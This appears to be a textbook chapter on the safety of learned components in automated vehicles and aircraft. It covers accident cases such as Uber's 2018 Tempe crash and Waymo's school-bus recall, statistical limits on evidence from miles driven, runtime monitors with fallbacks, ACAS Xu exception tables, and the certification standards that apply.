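Suppose a fleet of test cars records a million encounters with objects on the road, and 50 types of object, such as a loose mattress, appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next encounter involves a new type is 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. Kalai and colleagues apply the same count to language models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model without further training to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

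The estimate depends on how finely people divide objects into types, since a blue mattress could count as a new type or an old one. It also assumes that future encounters come from the same source as past ones, so it fails when the cars move to another country or a new kind of scooter goes on sale. It measures only how often new types appear, so a plastic bag counts the same as a fallen power line.

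If 1 in 20,000 encounters is with a new type of object, a car with 100 encounters an hour would have one about every 200 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would have about five every hour.

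## Accidents and operating records of automated vehicles

A dangerous encounter can involve only familiar types of object. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Investigators' reconstruction from the car's data shows both consistency and completeness failing within six seconds.

### Tempe, March 2018

The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, was travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour on a dry, lit street in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

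| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
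| 1.5 | unknown object | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system recorded no sensor faults. The sensors were detecting the same woman as she crossed the road, so the changes in her label were a failure of consistency. They were especially harmful because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, which left it with no record of her movement to show that she was crossing.

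The software's list of things a pedestrian might do was incomplete because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from the woman's movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber knew about jaywalkers. Its training course prepared operators for them, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

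The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms, which also make detectors of unfamiliar inputs hard to use. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres per hour.

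The delay probably made less difference than the limit on how fast braking could build up. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision, and with the limit set at 5 metres per second cubed, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 kilometres per hour, or to about 37 with the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later.

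Uber also removed the delay, made the software keep an object's history when its label changes, and added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. This result is good evidence that the changes address this crash, but weak evidence about other crashes, since Uber's engineers already knew what had happened.

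The fault therefore lay in several parts of the system. Classifying objects is normally the job of a learned component, while the discarded history and the braking delay were explicit design decisions. The missing goal was a gap in the specification. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and Volvo's system avoided her in 17.

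### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to the US Justice Department, it did not detect that she was underneath, tried to pull over, and dragged her more than 20 feet (six metres).

Cruise explained that the system had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises a review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb and had no reason to move.

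Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but it is an unacceptable output when a person is under the car, so the system failed to meet adequate completeness. Most of the fault lay in perception. For example, the system detected the person's legs only briefly although they stayed in view, which is also a failure of consistency. But the specification was partly at fault too, because it could have required the taxi to stay where it was after any collision with a person until somebody had checked underneath.

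### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some of them had stopped for a bus and then driven on too early.

Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. This feature caused no trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and started moving.

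As in rows 3 and 4 of the braking table, two rules applied at once and required opposite actions. The car's behaviour was also inconsistent, since it changed while the bus's signals stayed the same. The basic fault was that neither rule had priority over the other, and the change to the predictor exposed it. Waymo does not state in its filing whether the predictor is a learned component. The repair gives priority to remaining stationary for the bus.

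Waymo finished installing the repair on 17 November 2025, but violations continued. The Austin school district told CBS News that the company had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

In a later case with a different cause, the software abstained correctly but the human fallback gave the wrong answer. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings that a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

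In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had installed the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

### Dark traffic signals

A power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and switched off traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars held up traffic while waiting for an answer.

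This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. Delays are short if the cars send 30 requests a minute, but if they send 50, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait 15 minutes.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that, in at least one case, emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold.

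Stopping and asking for help is acceptable only if help arrives in time, so this was a failure of adequate completeness under a deadline. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that it appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and was still adapting them to its larger fleet.

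The specification was reasonable for one car at one traffic signal without power, but inadequate for a fleet. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, and such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each vehicle as independent.

### Flood water and road works

Two recalls in 2026 concerned hazards that any list of road conditions would include. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not safely cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected the water, slowed down and carried on. The fault was in the car's response to the water, so a better detector of unusual inputs would not have helped.

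Waymo's interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles was to keep them off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrows the operational design domain but doesn't correct how the cars respond to flooded roads. It also depends on predicting where flooding will occur.

The other recall covered 3,871 vehicles that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes the fault to the system prioritizing other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so perception, decision logic or both may have been responsible. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway service.

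On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department told CBS News that these incidents occurred despite corrections Waymo made after May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The corrections evidently did not cover every form of construction zone.

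### Warsaw, 1993

Conventional software can fail in much the same way. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in the rain at Warsaw. The aircraft's designers wanted to prevent anyone from deploying the ground spoilers (panels that destroy the wings' lift) or the engines' reverse thrust in the air. The software allowed the spoilers only if both main landing-gear legs carried enough weight or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required weight on both legs.

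The pilots expected a crosswind and banked the aircraft, so it touched down on its right leg. The wheels slid on the wet runway and did not spin up. The left leg came down about nine seconds later, more than halfway along the runway, and the software did not release the spoilers and reverse thrust until then. The aircraft ran off the end and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Polish investigators criticised the crew's decisions as well as the design.

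The rule was repeatable and formally complete, since it gave a definite answer for every combination of weight and wheel speed. It lacked adequate completeness because it gave the wrong answer for a landing on one leg with sliding wheels. No learned component was involved, and an engineer could read the faulty condition, see which landings it excluded and change it. If a learned component produced the changing labels in Tempe, as is usual, there was no such line of code for an engineer to read and change.

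### The rule of three

These cases show that failures happen, but not how often. For that, an engineer needs the number of miles driven as well.

Let p be the probability of a failure in any one mile, and suppose that it is the same for every mile and that miles are independent. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn).

If vehicles fail at a constant rate of p per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is exp(−pn). This probability is 5% when p = 2.996/n, or about 3/n, and lower when the failure rate is higher. After n miles without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile.

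Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, applied this to road deaths in a well-known study from 2016. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse, it has to drive

2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurs on the way, the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

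Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far more driving if the difference is small. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause m deaths, the fleet causes about 0.8m, with a standard deviation of √(0.8m). For this 0.2m difference to exceed 1.645 standard deviations, m must be at least 54, which takes about 5 billion miles.

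Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Even if no one had died in those miles, the rule of three would have excluded only death rates above about 490 times the human rate. The operators could also intervene, so the miles did not test the software alone. Uber's crash reports also contained little warning, since another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents.

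### Waymo's crash rates

In December 2025, Waymo reported more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. At the rate above, human drivers would cause an average of 1.09 deaths over 100 million miles, with a 34% chance of causing none. That distance alone is therefore not enough to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. The most recent figures are Waymo's own calculations, reported in Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although the number of its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet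 grew. This outside analysis supports the claim of improvement but does not compare the cars with human drivers.

Comparisons of crash rates between automated vehicles and human drivers are open to several criticisms. People do not report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate the human rate. The human rate should also come from similar roads and weather, because a company can keep its cars out of conditions that human drivers face. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so an automated vehicle could crash less often than that average and still crash more often than a sober driver in a new car.

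Small counts also make the estimates uncertain, particularly for serious crashes. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes and the fleet had two, the reduction would be 95%, but chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from 82% to 99%. Even so, these objections would cancel the reported difference in injuries only if the estimate of the human rate were more than five times too high.

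The figures also depend on honest reporting. Cruise admitted submitting a false report about its 2023 crash to NHTSA, as the Justice Department announced.

### Good averages and inconsistent behaviour

A low overall crash rate is weak evidence of safe behaviour in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and an automated fleet has 0.72, which is 82% fewer. Now suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and on those miles the fleet has 40 injury crashes per million, ten times the human rate. The fleet's overall rate rises only to 0.724, which is still about 82% below the human rate.

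The real school-bus violations had even less effect on the crash rate, because Waymo reported no collisions from them. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company cited thousands of safe encounters with school buses every week, which can be true even though it had at least two dozen violations in Austin at the time. Waymo added that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, but a fair comparison would need the number of buses each group encountered.

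A crash can also happen without an obvious failure of either requirement. Land Line reports that in January 2026 a child in Santa Monica stepped out between queued cars into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour. The car braked but hit her, and she suffered minor injuries. Investigators have not yet determined whether the car should have been going more slowly so close to a school.

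Counting violations by type of situation gives much better evidence about consistency than total mileage does. By the rule of three, 3,000 consecutive school-bus encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1 in 1,000. A company with thousands of encounters a week could collect that evidence quickly. It would have to review every encounter, since a lack of citations may only mean that nobody saw the violations.

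### New software, old miles

The rule of three assumes that p stays constant, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version drives 12 million miles. If a version causes no deaths, we can conclude only that its death rate is below 25 per 100 million miles, which is 23 times the human rate. Combining the miles from many versions gives a tighter bound, but it applies to their average death rate, not to that of the version now on the road.

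Miles driven before a software update still have some value as evidence if most of the system is unchanged, but someone has to show which parts of the old record still apply. An update may also make the cars safer, as Uber's changes after Tempe were meant to do. Waymo's August 2025 release altered how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour, which changed the effect of an older rule about priority vehicles. Miles driven before the release gave no evidence of how the new predictor and the old rule would work together. The first known incident happened on 22 September, about a week after Waymo had deployed the release widely, and its engineers did not identify the cause until October.

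## Monitors, fallbacks and what standards accept as proof

When a company retrains a car's neural network, the miles the old network drove lose much of their value as evidence. This matters less if the car stays safe whatever the network does. Engineers try to achieve that with a monitor, a separate and much simpler component that checks the situation as the car drives. The monitor hands control to a fallback, such as emergency braking, while the fallback can still prevent harm.

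### Taking over in time

Suppose a network controls the speed of a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second. Ten times a second, the monitor works out whether the fallback could still stop the car if the network kept control for another tenth of a second and did the worst thing possible:

1. The network accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the most the engine allows. The car covers 3.0 metres and reaches 30.3 metres per second.
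2. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, during which the car covers another 6.1 metres.
3. Stopping from 30.3 metres per second takes 30.3² / (2 × 8), or 57.4 metres.
4. The distance reading may be 0.1 metres too high.

These distances add up to 66.6 metres. The monitor leaves the network in control if the measured distance exceeds that, and otherwise it brakes until the car stops. With the repaired braking table, braking did not start until 40 metres.

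The proof that this works, like the proof for the speed limiter, uses an invariant, which is that the fallback can still stop the car before the obstacle. The invariant holds at the start if the car is far enough away. The monitor leaves the network in control only after checking that the invariant will hold at the next check. If the next check fails, the fallback brakes at once, and the previous check guarantees that the car will stop in time.

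The proof does not depend on how the network works, so it still holds after retraining. The car will stop even if the network contradicts itself, misjudges an unfamiliar scene or outputs nothing. For this one hazard, the system therefore meets adequate completeness even though its learned component does not. Computer scientists call this design a Simplex architecture.

The monitor does not make the network consistent. The network may still brake lightly for one picture and not at all for a nearly identical one, as long as the car is far enough away for both responses to be safe. The monitor also has a threshold, so the car behaves differently at 66.5 and 66.7 metres. This is acceptable because braking is safe at both distances, just as both decisions were safe in the middle zone before the yellow light.

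The proof depends on its assumptions about the road. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, stopping would take about 230 metres, and a monitor designed for a dry road would take over far too late.

### What the monitor can see

The monitor also needs a correct distance. A radar can measure the distance to a large metal object without machine learning, but recognising a pedestrian in a camera image usually requires a learned component. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of system. In an "assuredly guarded" system, the monitor, or guard, uses no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. In an "unassuredly guarded" system, the monitor relies on learned perception and may share the faults it is supposed to catch.

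Their example of an assuredly guarded system is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back. A self-driving car is usually not assuredly guarded, because its monitor can only check a planned manoeuvre against a map of the surrounding road users that was produced by a learned component.

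A car could instead have a simple monitor like the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this incomplete because forward collisions are only one hazard among many. They cite US data that sort 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which existing emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. But the monitor may not need to recognise every cause of an accident, since only a few responses are useful at the last second, mainly braking and swerving.

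They suggest combining several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified most thoroughly. In a car, a learned driving system could have a second learned system to check its safety and simple emergency braking as a backup to both. The second learned system would make emergency stops rarer, so people might tolerate their abruptness. But if both learned systems use the same map and a pedestrian is missing from it, only the emergency braking can protect that pedestrian.

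Sometimes the designer can change the task instead. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise other traffic. The restriction makes the bus somewhat less useful, but it allows for a monitor that engineers can verify.

### One failure in 100,000 hours or one in 2,000

For a monitor that can miss things, let λ be the rate at which the learned component produces dangerous outputs, and m the share of those outputs that the monitor misses. The system's failure rate is

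λ × m.

If the component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of these errors, the system fails once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous driving. But if the monitor misses half of them, the system fails once in 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks.

The same monitor can produce both figures. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in fog, and the monitor misses 0.5% of hazards in clear weather but 50% in fog. A test that samples hazards evenly over the driving time gives an average miss rate of about 1%. But suppose the component makes 100 dangerous errors in 100,000 hours, 90 of them in fog. The monitor misses 45 of those 90 and almost none of the other ten. The system therefore fails about once in 2,200 hours, even though the test measured the monitor's 1% miss rate correctly.

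Multiplying two failure probabilities is only valid if the failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to claim that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together only once in 100 million. They accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but argue that nobody has a feasible way to confirm independence. They add that some situations are hard to interpret and may cause every component to fail at once. For example, they doubt that any training set included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as in the Cruise accident.

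Measuring m directly is also slow. By the rule of three, an engineer must observe 300 dangerous errors, all caught by the monitor, to be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than 1% of such errors. If the component makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, observing 300 takes about 300,000 hours.

Engineers can speed this up by injecting faults. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm that grasps space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements, including where the arm should grasp and how much force it should apply, and built monitors that detected injected faults in simulation and on a physical test rig. The experiments also exposed requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation but ran into the limits of real hardware. This is useful evidence that the monitors work, but only for faults that somebody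 thought to inject, and the errors a network makes in fog may look quite different.

Unnecessary interventions add risk too. If the monitor wrongly brakes f times an hour and each false stop has a probability r of causing a crash, the total failure rate is λm + fr. With one false stop in 100 hours and one crash per 1,000 false stops, false stops cause one crash in 100,000 hours. That doubles the risk in the better case above, so making the monitor more sensitive can leave the car less safe.

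### When there is nowhere to stop

Emergency braking is a good fallback because a stationary car is usually, though not always, safer than a moving one. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is flying at 50 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted airspace, and the fallback can bank it at 30 degrees. The tightest turn has a radius of

v² / (g tan 30°) = 50² / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 440 metres,

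so the monitor has to take over at least 440 metres from the edge, and earlier still to allow for wind and delays. After the turn the aircraft is still in the air. The fallback has to keep flying it, avoid other traffic and land it before the fuel runs out. It must therefore meet adequate completeness by itself for the rest of the flight, which is a much harder requirement than applying the brakes.

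Even landing can be dangerous in the wrong place. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones for inspecting underground mines, where there is no satellite navigation and the radio signal may fail. The fallback was for the drone to retrace its route and land where it started. The developers still had to analyse the hazards of the return flight, which included hitting the mine's walls and, in the worst case, causing a fire or explosion.

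A human pilot is the traditional fallback for automated flight, but needs time to respond. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 200 feet per second each get 2,000 feet closer in the five seconds a pilot might take.

For some functions, the system can correct a wrong output instead of giving up the function. This requires engineers to know in advance where the learned component is wrong, which they can find out for only a few tasks, including collision avoidance.

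### A network with a list of its mistakes

ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, chooses its advice from large tables. Even a reduced ACAS Xu table needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes, so researchers trained small neural networks to imitate the tables, including the prototypes that Katz and colleagues verified. These networks sometimes give different advice from the tables.

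The errors also tend to occur in regions that call for a manoeuvre. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks imitate the table much better where the right advice is "clear of conflict". One network matched 97.76% of the entries in one test set and only 57.44% in another. An average over all entries would hide this weakness, because most encounters need no manoeuvre.

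*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021) describes a hybrid design that combines the network with a small table of exceptions. Engineers compare the network with the original table and store the correct advice wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system checks the table of exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built hybrids for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They checked every entry in the original tables:

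| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The turn system has about 7,500 exceptions and the climb system about 810,000. Both fit in the computer's 512 megabytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the larger system from 223 to about 20 MiB. On a desktop computer, each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and ACAS X needs only one answer a second.

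This monitor has a miss rate of exactly zero on the table's entries. A worse network would only need a longer list of exceptions. Christensen and colleagues could train and test on the same data, normally a serious mistake, because they checked every entry the network has to handle.

The guarantee has three limits. It covers only the points in the table, and a real encounter almost always falls between them, so the system uses the nearest point. If the 41 bearings in the turn system are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder 20,000 feet away may be almost 1,600 feet to one side of where the system assumes it is. Two nearly identical encounters can also round to different points and get different advice. Damour and colleagues avoided the gaps between points by dividing a reduced set of encounters into 304,000 boxes and using verification tools to check the network's advice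 throughout each box. For boxes that the tools could not confirm, they stored the table's advice. Christensen and colleagues report that the networks agreed with the table in about 95% of cases but took up 122 megabytes or more.

The systems are also much simpler than the real ones. The turn system fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable table for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries per network instead of 53,792. They warn against using their sizes as estimates for a certified product.

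The method's most important limit is that it requires a finite table of right answers. Engineers had calculated one for collision avoidance before they trained any network. Nobody has such a table for camera images, so nobody can list all of a pedestrian detector's mistakes.

### Complete requirements, on paper

Standards for conventional safety-critical systems contain both of Jaffe and Leveson's requirements, consistency and completeness. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, requires safety requirements to be complete and free of contradictions. It also requires a safety case, which must argue that the safety requirements are complete and that the evidence satisfies them (Zhang and Li, 2019, *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*). DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, calls for developers to analyse the requirements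 they receive for ambiguities, inconsistencies and undefined conditions.

These demands apply to documents and to the code that implements them. DO-178C also requires developers of the most critical code to show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "v ≥ 10 and d < 40" in the braking table, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true.

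A neural network can pass such a test without the result being useful evidence about its behaviour. Its code mostly repeats the same multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, so a few inputs can exercise every line and every decision. The same inputs would do so whether the network was well trained or had random weights. The braking table's thresholds are written into the conditions that the test covers, but a network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that the test treats as data.

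Zhang and Li compared 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 with nine goals in IEC 61508, an older general functional-safety standard on which several industries base their own. Completeness was among the most studied goals, but few researchers had worked on repeatability. At the time, the standard did not recommend AI techniques for any safety functions.

### Why certifiers ask for more than testing

Aviation limits the probability of failure for an aircraft's functions, but its software standard, DO-178C, assigns no failure rate to software. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. That life is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, so the limit is about one failure in a billion hours. ISO 26262 similarly limits the rate of random hardware failures, to less than one in 100 million hours at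 its strictest level, but treats software faults as mistakes that developers must avoid or remove.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the aviation limit. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running at once. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how prior knowledge reduces the testing needed. If engineers understand the software well enough to be 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults, then after n hours without a failure they can expect about another 10n hours without one. Without that confidence, the chance of surviving n more hours is only about 50%. A small fleet that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year therefore needs 10,000 hours of testing, and its first year in service provides evidence for the next.

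This argument explains why certifiers care so much about design reviews and complete requirements. If nobody can explain why a learned component should be free of dangerous faults, the initial 95% has no justification, and the multiplier of ten no longer applies.

### From "never" to "rarely enough"

Newer documents accept that engineers cannot write complete requirements for perception. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when glare hides a pedestrian from a camera. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

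ISO 21448 therefore requires evidence that unacceptable outputs are rare enough, rather than adequate completeness. For example, a company that accepts one hazardous event in 10 million kilometres would need to drive 30 million kilometres without one, by the rule of three. A learned component can meet this requirement, but somebody has to choose the acceptable rate.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to AI in road vehicles and includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems (ISO, 2024). It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full international standard.

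The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), expects evidence that an AI system performs "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". That evidence includes tests of robustness, controls on the quality of the training data, and monitoring in service. The effort should match the risk, and a tool whose outputs somebody else checks fully and independently may need no approval of its own. EASA adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

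In its guidance, EASA also asks developers to set a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA considers the usual statistical limits too loose for large networks. Their hybrid replaces the statistical limit with an exhaustive check, so the difference in performance is zero for every table entry. Few systems with a learned component can return to an absolute requirement in this way.

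EASA's first proposal for formal rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, is partly a response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects it to maintain the present level of safety and eventually to cover more areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing ED-324, also known as ARP6983, a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with the supporting material due in June 2027.

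Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. "Consistently" means that performance should not deteriorate. A system that is always 95% accurate could meet this consistency requirement while giving different answers to equivalent questions. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

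A law of July 2026 postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for them, and EASA's proposal is meant to do this.

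| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Functional safety of road vehicles | In use; second edition from 2018 |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | In use since 2011 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction in road vehicles | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in general | Published in January 2024; guidance only |
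| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, in three parts | Draft; ISO/IEC closed comments on part 3 on 11 April 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | AI in European aviation | Proposal; EASA published it on 10 November 2025 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Technical guidance on AI, now including reinforcement learning | Proposal from 3 June 2026; EASA allowed ten weeks for comments |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft systems | Draft |
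| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

The documents written specifically for AI are guidance, drafts, or laws whose obligations do not yet apply, so a company that wants approval for a learned component today has to argue much of its case from first principles.

### Building the argument

A safety case organizes the argument for a system's safety into a hierarchy of claims. The claim "the car stops for pedestrians" might rest on claims about the detector, the brakes and road conditions, each with its own evidence.

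AMLAS, a method from the University of York, does this for a learned component in six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The early stages turn a requirement on the car into one on the network. "Stop for pedestrians on the crossing" might become "detect 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres, with a position error below half a metre". The developers then have to justify these numbers, explain why the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and show that the verification data are independent of the training data.

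An argument can easily go wrong in this translation because misses in successive video frames, like false alarms, are not independent. A detector that misses pedestrians in only 5% of frames may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat ten frames in a row. A requirement on single frames therefore supports a claim about stopping only if the developers also limit long runs of misses.

SACE, also from York, covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings. It adds a stage for operation outside the intended context, in which engineers have to show that the system detects when it is leaving its operational design domain and stays safe until it returns or stops. Testing the learned component alone cannot establish this part of adequate completeness. Neither method sets an acceptable failure rate, and a well-organised argument can still rest on a false assumption.

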